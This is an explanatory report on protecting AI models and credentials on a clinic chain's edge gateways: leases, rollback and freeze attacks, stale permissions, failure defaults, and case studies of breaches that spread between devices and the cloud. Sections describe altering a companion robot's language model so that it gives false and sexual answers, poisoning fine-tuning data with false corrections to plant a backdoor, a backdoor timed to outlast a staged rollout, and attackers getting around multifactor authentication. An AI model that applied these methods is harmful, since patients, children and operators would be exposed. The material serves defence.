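The gateway needs a clock to check whether a lease has ended. If a lease runs from 9 am on Monday to 9 am on Tuesday, a thief who keeps setting the clock back to Monday could use the gateway indefinitely.

If the gateway keeps its record of the latest time on the disk, rejecting any earlier time isn't enough. A thief could copy the whole disk on Monday and restore it every evening, which would also reset the record. The gateway needs to keep the time somewhere the thief can't rewrite, such as a protected clock with its own battery. It could instead use a protected counter to measure how long it has been running since the last renewal. A thief could pause this counter by switching the gateway off, but would still get no more than $L$ hours of use.

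Servers can catch a wrong clock when a device asks for a renewal. NVIDIA's licensing system for virtual GPUs (shares of a GPU assigned to virtual machines) refuses a licence if the client's and server's clocks differ by more than 10 minutes. NVIDIA's *NLS client fails to acquire a license* says this is meant to prevent problems from clocks being turned back, but a common cause of refusals is a machine that hasn't adjusted for daylight saving time. A chain that made this mistake on all its gateways could have 200 renewals refused on one Sunday. The check also doesn't stop a thief who never asks for a renewal.

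### If the attacker has already copied the weights

When a lease expires, it doesn't disable copied weights, because the copy can run on a computer that doesn't check leases. A thief who already has administrator rights can copy the clinic model to a USB drive in seconds, so even a one-hour lease is too long to prevent the theft.

The lease still helps against a thief who has no way in yet and is waiting for a new flaw like Kaiser's. If the model key has expired and the gateway has erased it, the thief can't use a later flaw to recover the weights unless another key on the gateway can decrypt them. The lease also limits how long the thief can query the model to train an imitation.

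### Restoring old software and old policies

An attacker may be able to reinstall an old software release with a known flaw because its signature is still valid. This is called a rollback attack, and it works on policies too. A dismissed doctor could regain access if someone restored the policy from before the dismissal.

The usual defence is to include a version number in the signed file and have the device reject any file whose number is lower than the highest it has accepted. As with the clock, the device should store that highest number in a hardware counter that can only increase. If the number were stored on disk, an attacker could reset it by restoring an old copy of the disk.

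The IETF's *RFC 9124*, a document on firmware updates for connected devices, explains that a counter doesn't fully protect a device that has been offline for a long time. Suppose a gateway runs version 12 of its software, the newest is version 15, and version 13 has a known flaw. An attacker who offers version 13 gets past the counter because 13 is higher than 12, and the gateway has no record of version 15.

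Expiry dates can stop an offline device from acting on an old permission. If the permission to install version 13 expired last month, the gateway will reject the update, as long as its clock is right. When the threat comes from the network, the IETF suggests asking the user to confirm the date. If the user is the attacker, it suggests checking with a trusted time server, which means the gateway has to be online before it can install anything. The last update for a discontinued product shouldn't have an expiry date, since nothing will replace it.

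The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates, combines version numbers with expiry dates. The expiry dates help a device detect freeze attacks, in which an attacker keeps sending it the same old information to hide newer updates. An automated service frequently signs a small timestamp file that identifies the current release information. The device checks the file's signature, then its version number, then whether it has expired. If an attacker keeps sending an old timestamp file, the file eventually expires and the device reports a possible freeze attack. The device's designer decides what it does after that.

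An attacker who obtained the signing keys could also use version numbers to block genuine updates. If the attacker issued a policy numbered 1,000,000, the gateway would then reject the company's genuine version 43 as a rollback. The Update Framework calls this a fast-forward attack, and devices recover by deleting certain stored version records after the owner replaces the keys. Deleting records wouldn't lower a hardware counter, but the company could reduce the risk by limiting how far one update can advance it.

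A gateway that has been offline for months may also have outdated signing keys. With The Update Framework, it downloads every version of the key list it missed, in order. Each version must be signed with keys from both the previous list and the new one, so the gateway can catch up without having to trust an unfamiliar key.

### Old permissions on new notes

A genuine, unexpired policy can still expose information if it is older than the information it protects. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues) describes this problem in the system that stores permissions for Google services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube. Zanzibar keeps copies of more than two trillion access lists in data centres around the world, and a copy may be slightly out of date.

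In one of their examples, Alice removes Bob from a document and then asks Charlie to add something to it. Bob should not see the addition. But if the system checks Bob's access against a copy of the list from before his removal, it will show him the new text. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. If $T_p$ is the time of the permissions that the system checks, $T_r$ the time of the removal and $T_c$ the time of the new content, the error happens when

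$$T_p < T_r < T_c$$

Zanzibar prevents this with a token called a zookie. When Charlie saves his text, Zanzibar checks his permission against the latest list and returns a zookie containing the time of that check. The document service stores the zookie with the text. Whenever Bob asks to read the text, Zanzibar has to use permissions at least as recent as the zookie, which include his removal. A nearby copy of the list is recent enough for most checks, so Zanzibar usually doesn't have to contact a distant data centre.

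A similar error could occur in a clinic. Suppose a patient complains about a nurse, and headquarters removes the nurse's access to the patient's record at 9 am. The clinic has been offline since 8 am, so headquarters phones the doctor there to say that the nurse no longer has access. At 10 am the doctor writes a note about the complaint on the gateway. The gateway still has the 8 am policy and shows the nurse the note.

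Zanzibar's remedy only partly works here. If headquarters stamps each note it sends with the current policy version, a gateway with policy 41 can hide a note stamped 42 until the newer policy arrives. This would help when notes and policy arrive separately, for instance if the gateway updates notes every minute and the policy once an hour. But an offline gateway can't get a current stamp for a note that the doctor writes locally. Until it reconnects, the gateway could show such notes only to their author and anyone the author names, though this would sometimes hide a note from a colleague who needed it.

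The order of policy changes matters too. In another of Pang and colleagues' examples, Alice removes Bob from a folder before Charlie moves new documents into it, and the documents inherit the folder's permissions. If a system applies the second change without the first, Bob can read the new documents. A gateway that reconnects after an outage should apply all the changes it missed together, or in their original order, before it grants any access.

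### Failing open, failing closed and reduced service

A system fails open if it keeps granting access when it can't check for changes to permissions, and fails closed if it refuses access. It can also allow some functions and block others.

Azure IoT Edge, Microsoft's software for running programs on edge devices, keeps allowing access when it can't check whether that access has been revoked. According to Microsoft, a device that has synchronised with the cloud once can work offline indefinitely. Its local hub authenticates programs and connected devices in place of the cloud, even after they restart. The device updates its list of connected devices when it reconnects to the cloud. If the clinic company cancelled a stolen tablet's access during an outage, a gateway running this software would presumably keep accepting the tablet until the gateway reconnected and updated its list.

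The company might also not notice that a gateway was offline, because its status in the cloud portal can stay at "200 OK". By default, outgoing messages expire after two hours if the gateway can't deliver them. Under the exponential model, 61% of the clinics' outages would last longer than that. If the gateways sent their access records as ordinary messages, the company could lose evidence of what someone did during an outage. The company can extend the limit, but the gateway also needs enough disk space to hold the messages.

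This default seems at odds with Microsoft's own advice to release weights, keys and data on a lease that ends when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. IoT Edge is a general platform, and many of its users may care more about keeping a factory sensor running than about revoking access. A customer who wants a lease on a model would have to add one.

AWS chose the opposite default for Greengrass. According to AWS's *Authenticating clients while offline*, a gateway can store the details of nearby devices and use them to authenticate those devices when it can't reach the cloud. By default, the stored details are valid for only one minute, which effectively turns offline authentication off. Customers can raise the limit to 2,147,483,647 minutes, or about 4,000 years. AWS advises them to weigh their security needs against how long they expect to be offline.

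Gemini on customer-owned servers fails closed after 30 minutes without attestation, while Google gives customers' own programs a week. The shorter limit makes sense for Google, which has more to lose from a stolen Gemini than from a customer's stolen program, but a hospital that relied on Gemini would need a plan for working without it when an outage lasts longer than 30 minutes.

Failing closed can also be hard to undo. On Azure Local, Microsoft's system for running cloud services in a customer's building, Kubernetes clusters use certificates that last 30 days. Microsoft warns that a cluster left offline for longer may stop working, and that the customer may have to delete and redeploy it.

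Azure Local itself has a gentler limit. According to Microsoft's *Azure Local FAQ*, a system that hasn't synchronised for 30 days keeps its existing virtual machines running but can't create new ones. NVIDIA reduces service in stages. According to its *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, an unlicensed virtual GPU starts at full speed, slows down after 20 minutes, and stops running general-purpose GPU calculations after 24 hours. These limits encourage customers to reconnect or pay, but neither would stop a thief from using a model that was already running on the first day.

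The clinics need different rules for different requests, because the harm from a wrong refusal varies:

| Request during an outage | Suitable rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a dose in the published drug list | Fail open | Delay could hurt a patient, and the list isn't secret |
| Ask the model about a patient | Reduced service: allow it for staff with valid tokens until the lease ends | Staff need the model, but a thief shouldn't have it indefinitely |
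| Have the model order a routine blood test | Defer until the connection returns | The order can usually wait for a fresh check |
| Add a user or export the weights | Fail closed | A mistake could be permanent, and the task isn't urgent |

Deferring the blood test follows Microsoft's advice to run risky AI operations only where the hardware can protect the assets and provide acceptable evidence, and otherwise to defer or revalidate them. When the gateway reconnects, it should check each waiting order against the current policy, not the one in force when the doctor placed it. A doctor should also confirm that the patient still needs the test and that nobody has already ordered it by phone.

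## How does a break-in on one side reach the other?

When a clinic's gateway reconnects after an outage, it sends headquarters its stored data and fetches the updates and policies it missed. Each side accepts the other's messages because they come with a valid credential. An attacker who has taken over one side can therefore often use those messages to reach the other.

| Case | System | Does it involve AI? | Who got in |
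|---|---|---|---|
| Shark, 2026 | Robot vacuums | Yes, but the flaw was in the access rules | A researcher |
| DJI Romo, 2026 | Robot vacuums | Yes, but the flaw was in the access rules | Researchers |
| Unitree G1, 2026 | Humanoid robots | Yes, but the flaws were in setup and access checks | A researcher |
| Eiliko, 2026 | Toy robots that talk using a language model | Yes, and the intruder changed the model's answers | A researcher |
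| Rabbit R1, 2024 | A pocket AI assistant | Yes, but the flaw was in how the company stored its keys | A group of hobbyists |
| Exchange, 2025 | Company email | No | Nobody, as far as was known in August 2025 |
| Storm-0501, 2025 | Company accounts and cloud storage | No | Criminals |
| Stryker, 2026 | A medical company's office devices | No | A group backed by Iran |

In these cases, researchers and hobbyists broke into the AI products, while the destructive attacks hit ordinary office systems. The office cases show only how a break-in spreads through a hybrid system, but a company running AI on 200 gateways would probably manage those gateways with similar accounts and tools.

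### One device's credential opens the others

Robot vacuums and similar devices often communicate with the cloud through named channels called topics. A device publishes its status to one topic and subscribes to another to receive commands. If the clinics' gateways worked this way, the access rule for gateway 17 could be broad or narrow:

```
Broad:   publish and subscribe to   gateways/*

Narrow:  publish to     gateways/17/status
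         subscribe to   gateways/17/commands
```

With the broad rule, whoever holds gateway 17's credential can read every other gateway's messages and send commands to all of them.

Each Shark vacuum used a certificate to identify itself to AWS. According to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026), a researcher called tokay0 took one apart and found that its certificate allowed him to send and read messages for any Shark device in the same AWS region, a geographical group of data centres. He tested this on two vacuums he had bought. With the certificate from one, he could control the other and, on models with the hardware, get its live camera picture, home map and Wi-Fi password.

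He also watched one region for 24 hours and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers. About 674,000 of those devices gave the kind of reply associated with the command feature, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). The count covers devices he saw on the network and doesn't show that anyone broke into them. He reported the flaw in March, and it was still open when *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026) covered it on 17 July. Shark's maker fixed it three days later by changing its cloud systems, so owners didn't have to install anything.

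DJI's Romo vacuum had a similar flaw. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his Romo with a game controller. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token that proved he owned it. The same token gave him access to thousands of other people's vacuums. According to *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs*, DJI's servers checked that a token was valid but did not properly check which device it was for. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) puts the number at roughly 7,000 devices in 24 countries.

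DJI gives a somewhat different history in *Security and Continuous Improvement*, saying it found the problem in an internal review in late January, before two researchers reported it. The company has since fixed its servers and found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data.

The security flaw in DJI's ROMO robot vacuums also affected some of the company's portable power stations, so it had little to do with the vacuums' AI. The OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) still classifies the case as an AI incident because the vacuums have cameras and navigate by themselves.

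A cloud service run by the robot maker Unitree would give a robot's secret key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. Security researcher Olivier Laflamme combined this flaw with others to take control of a nearby G1 humanoid robot over Bluetooth. He says the attack could spread from robot to robot, though he tested that only on two robots in one room. Unitree added an ownership check in July 2026.

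A database of robot security flaws, launched in December 2026 by a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, suggests that remote access is a more common problem than physical access. Of the 1,134 flaws the group assessed, attackers could exploit 897 over a network or from nearby, and only eight required touching the hardware. The database lists published flaws rather than attacks, and researchers may look for remote flaws more often. Still, a company that worries only about stolen gateways would overlook most of the known flaws.

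### The Rabbit R1's service keys

The Rabbit R1, a handheld AI assistant that went on sale in 2024, relied on other companies' cloud services, including ElevenLabs for its voice. Rabbit's servers used secret keys to access those services, which accepted requests from anyone who had a key. Developers had written some of the keys directly into the company's code.

According to rabbit (2024), an employee leaked internal code to a group of "hacktivists", so nobody had to extract these keys from a device. The group, Rabbitude, says in *rabbit data breach* that it gained access to the code on 16 May 2024 and could read every answer that any R1 had ever given. It also says the keys would have let it change the answers, replace the voices or disable every device. 404 Media's *Researchers prove Rabbit AI breach by sending email to us as admin* reports that the group proved it had some access by emailing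 journalists from Rabbit's internal addresses.

Rabbit disputes part of this. It says that someone with the ElevenLabs key could have temporarily stopped voice responses but couldn't have permanently disabled the devices. It also says that the stored answers didn't show who had asked or what the question was. That protects privacy less than it seems to, because an answer such as "Your HIV test is on Tuesday at 3" contains sensitive information even without a name.

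Rabbit replaced its keys, moved them into a dedicated system for storing secrets, and began adding automatic checks to stop developers from putting keys in code again. Replacing the keys briefly interrupted service on customers' devices. Based on its logs, the company believes the only misuse was a batch of defamatory emails. But Rabbit says it learned on 25 June that outsiders had working keys, 40 days after Rabbitude says it got in. Rabbitude says the company knew earlier and ignored the problem.

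### From the office network into the cloud

Many companies run Microsoft's Exchange email software partly on their own servers and partly in Microsoft's cloud. To exchange information, the two halves of older setups shared one service principal (a program's cloud identity), which caused the flaw CVE-2025-53786. According to *MDVM Guidance for CVE-2025-53786* (MotiBani, 2025), an attacker with administrator rights on the local server could use the shared identity to take control of the company's cloud email. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 8.0 out of 10 and had seen no attacks using it by 12 August 2025.

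On 7 August 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued the emergency directive *ED 25-02*, which gave federal agencies four days to act. They had to disconnect servers too old for the April update and install that update on the rest. The update alone did not remove the danger, so agencies also had to give their local servers a separate identity and delete the old keys from the shared one. Even agencies that had stopped using the hybrid setup had to delete the keys, because any left behind could still work.

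Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes how the criminal group Storm-0501 broke into a large company with several subsidiaries and got from its local network to the cloud. The group already had administrator rights on part of the local network. It took over a server that copies staff accounts and passwords to the cloud, and used that server's own account to map out who had access to what.

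The attackers then tried to log in to the cloud as several senior administrators. They apparently had valid passwords, but multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a phone app) and other login rules stopped them. So they moved to another subsidiary, where they found an account for a program with full administrator rights in the cloud and no second factor. They reset its password on the local network, and the copying server passed the new password on to the cloud. When they logged in, the system prompted them to set up a second factor, and they registered one of their own.

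Another rule required administrators to log in from a computer registered both locally and in the cloud. The attackers tried several machines before they found one that qualified. Once they controlled the cloud, they copied the company's data, deleted much of it along with backups, and demanded a ransom through Microsoft Teams.

The cloud had accepted administrators' passwords from the local network. Microsoft has since restricted the copying accounts, and it advises companies to give their top cloud administrators accounts with no connection to the local network. The clinic company should do this too. If headquarters copies its staff accounts to the cloud, and one of those accounts can manage the gateways, a break-in on an office PC could eventually reach all 200 clinics.

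### False data from a genuine gateway

An attacker who controls a gateway can also influence the cloud without gaining more access to it. Suppose doctors correct the local model's mistakes, and every three months the company uses 50,000 of these corrections, 250 from each gateway, to fine-tune the next version. The attacker could send false corrections, such as ones that recommend too high a dose of a certain drug. The cloud would accept them because they came from a real gateway with a valid credential.

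If each gateway has its own credential and a limit of 250 corrections, the attacker controls 0.5% of the data. That might still be enough to plant a narrow backdoor, so someone should review corrections about doses. But once the company discovers the theft, it can delete those 250 corrections and retrain. If all the gateways share one credential, the attacker can pose as any of them, and the company can't tell which of the 50,000 corrections are genuine.

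A compromised gateway can also falsely report that it is healthy, and under a broad rule like Shark's, an attacker might be able to send false reports for other gateways too. None of the eight cases involved false training data or false health reports, so the argument for guarding against them is based on reasoning rather than known attacks.

### From the cloud to every device

An attacker who controls the cloud side can reach the whole fleet at once, because the devices are built to follow commands from the cloud. The clearest example involving AI is the Eiliko, a companion robot made by Energize Lab. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that Azdoufal, who had found the Romo flaw, gained access to 13 million conversations and more than 31,000 profiles of children.

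Azdoufal could also change what the robots said. In a test with a reporter from The Verge, he remotely edited the memory of the reporter's robot and changed how its language model responded. The robot then called the reporter by the wrong name and said that the reporter's parents had died in a car crash and that the Earth was flat. It still advised against getting into a stranger's car, so some safeguards worked, but a later change made it give sexually explicit commands. Azdoufal says an attacker could do this to all 68,000 robots at once, though he demonstrated it on only one.

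On 11 March 2026, attackers abused the Microsoft Intune system that administrators at Stryker, a US medical technology company, use to manage office devices remotely. They wiped thousands of devices and briefly disabled electronic ordering, according to Cybersecurity Dive, which also reports a material effect on first-quarter earnings. Stryker acknowledged in its *Customer Updates* (2026) that some operations with personalised implants were rescheduled because of shipping delays.

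Stryker at first said it had found no malware. On 23 March, it corrected this and said the attackers had used a malicious file to hide their activity, though the file couldn't spread. The devices had worked as intended, since wiping a lost or stolen laptop on command is a normal function of Intune.

The same kind of command could disable all the clinics' gateways. If each one needed a two-hour visit, restoring them would take 400 hours, or ten working days for a team of five. Signing the model files wouldn't prevent this, because a wipe command doesn't involve a new model. Signatures do help if the attacker wants to replace the model, as long as the signing key isn't on the server that distributes updates. Otherwise, the attacker could sign a backdoored model and every gateway would install it.

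### One credential for 200 gateways, or one each

Suppose a burglar extracts a working credential from a stolen gateway. The credential lets a gateway read patient records at headquarters, send hard cases to the cloud model and submit corrections for training. Each clinic has 5,000 patients, and the cloud company allows 300 questions a day per gateway.

| | One shared credential | One narrow credential per gateway |
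|---|---|---|
| Patient records within reach | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Questions the thief can ask the cloud model | Up to 60,000 a day | Up to 300 a day |
| Time to collect a million answers for a surrogate model | 17 days | 9 years |
| Gateways the thief can impersonate | 200 | 1 |
| Other gateways cut off when the company cancels the credential | 199 | None |
| Work to replace it | 199 visits, or about 400 hours | One new credential for the replacement gateway |

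Somebody would notice a thief who used the whole shared allowance, because the clinics would have none left. Taking a tenth of it would be much harder to spot and would still produce a million answers in less than six months.

The visits are necessary because the company can't safely send a new shared credential over the network. Each gateway would have to prove its identity with the old credential, and the thief could do the same. If each gateway had its own way to prove its identity, such as a key in its chip, it wouldn't need the shared credential. Until the visits are finished, the company must either leave the old credential active, which lets the thief keep using it, or cut clinics off from headquarters.

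Separate credentials take more work to set up. If an engineer spent 15 minutes on each one by hand, 200 would take 50 hours, which is still an eighth of the work of replacing the shared credential once. The company would also need a system for renewing the separate credentials.

Giving each gateway its own credential isn't enough if every credential has broad permissions. Shark's certificates belonged to individual vacuums, but one worked across a region. The clinic company could easily cancel such a credential, but until it did, the thief could reach as much as with a shared one. Neither individual nor shared credentials protect the local model, since every gateway holds the same weights.

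### How well the defences work

The Stryker attack offers some evidence that separate identities help. Stryker says its connected products kept working because they ran on separate systems, some of them in Amazon's and Google's clouds. This is the company's own account, and the separation wasn't complete. One product used Microsoft's identity service for logins, though Stryker says the attack didn't involve that service. The evidence for Exchange is more indirect. The flaw shows the danger of a shared identity, but nobody has measured how many attacks a separate identity has prevented.

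The clearest case is for limiting what each device can reach. Whole fleets of Shark and DJI vacuums were exposed because they lacked such limits, and both companies could add them on their own servers without changing the devices. Security certifications are a poor substitute for testing these limits. For example, DJI lists three for the Romo in the same statement that describes the flaw. A better test for the clinics would be to try reading another clinic's records with one gateway's credential.

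Multifactor authentication blocked Storm-0501 in the first part of the company it attacked, but the group got into the second through a powerful account that didn't have it. A gateway can't answer a prompt on a phone, so multifactor authentication protects the accounts of people who manage gateways but not the gateways' own credentials.

None of the eight cases tests staged updates, in which a company installs a new version on a few devices before the rest. If the clinic company updated two gateways on the first day, 20 on the second and 178 on the third, a model that failed immediately would affect two clinics instead of 200. But an attacker could design a backdoor to stay inactive until the third day. Staging also makes most clinics wait two days for an urgent security fix, and it doesn't protect against a wipe command unless the company stages commands too.

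After the Stryker attack, CISA (2026) urged organisations to require a second administrator's approval for high-impact actions such as wiping devices, but it gave no figures on how well this works. The rule should stop an attacker who has stolen one administrator's account. However, the group Storm-0501 could probably have approved its own requests, because after taking over the cloud it set up a backdoor that let it log in as almost any user. The clinic company could make such self-approval harder by keeping the second approver's account in a separate login system.

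Protection against deletion also depends on who can switch it off. Storm-0501 had an administrator's rights, so it could remove many of the locks on the company's stored data. It could not remove some storage policies that forbid deletion, so it tried to encrypt the data they protected and delete the key. Microsoft's key service keeps deleted keys for 90 days by default so that the owner can recover them. The clinics could use a similar delay for their models and records, so that no single administrator could destroy the last copy immediately.

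Detection in the cloud has a mixed record. Attackers could exploit the Exchange flaw without leaving an "easily detectable and auditable trace", according to a warning quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft urges admins to plug severe Exchange security hole (CVE-2025-53786)*. The lack of known attacks is therefore less reassuring. Storm-0501's victim had monitoring software on only part of its network, and the attackers checked for it before acting.

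Giving each gateway its own credential should make unusual behaviour easier to see. A gateway that normally reads 40 patient records a day and suddenly reads 4,000 stands out. With a shared credential, the same 4,000 would be added to the chain's usual 8,000 and might look like a busy day. An alarm could suspend that gateway automatically, but its threshold would need to be high enough that a clinic running a vaccination day doesn't lose access to its patients' records.
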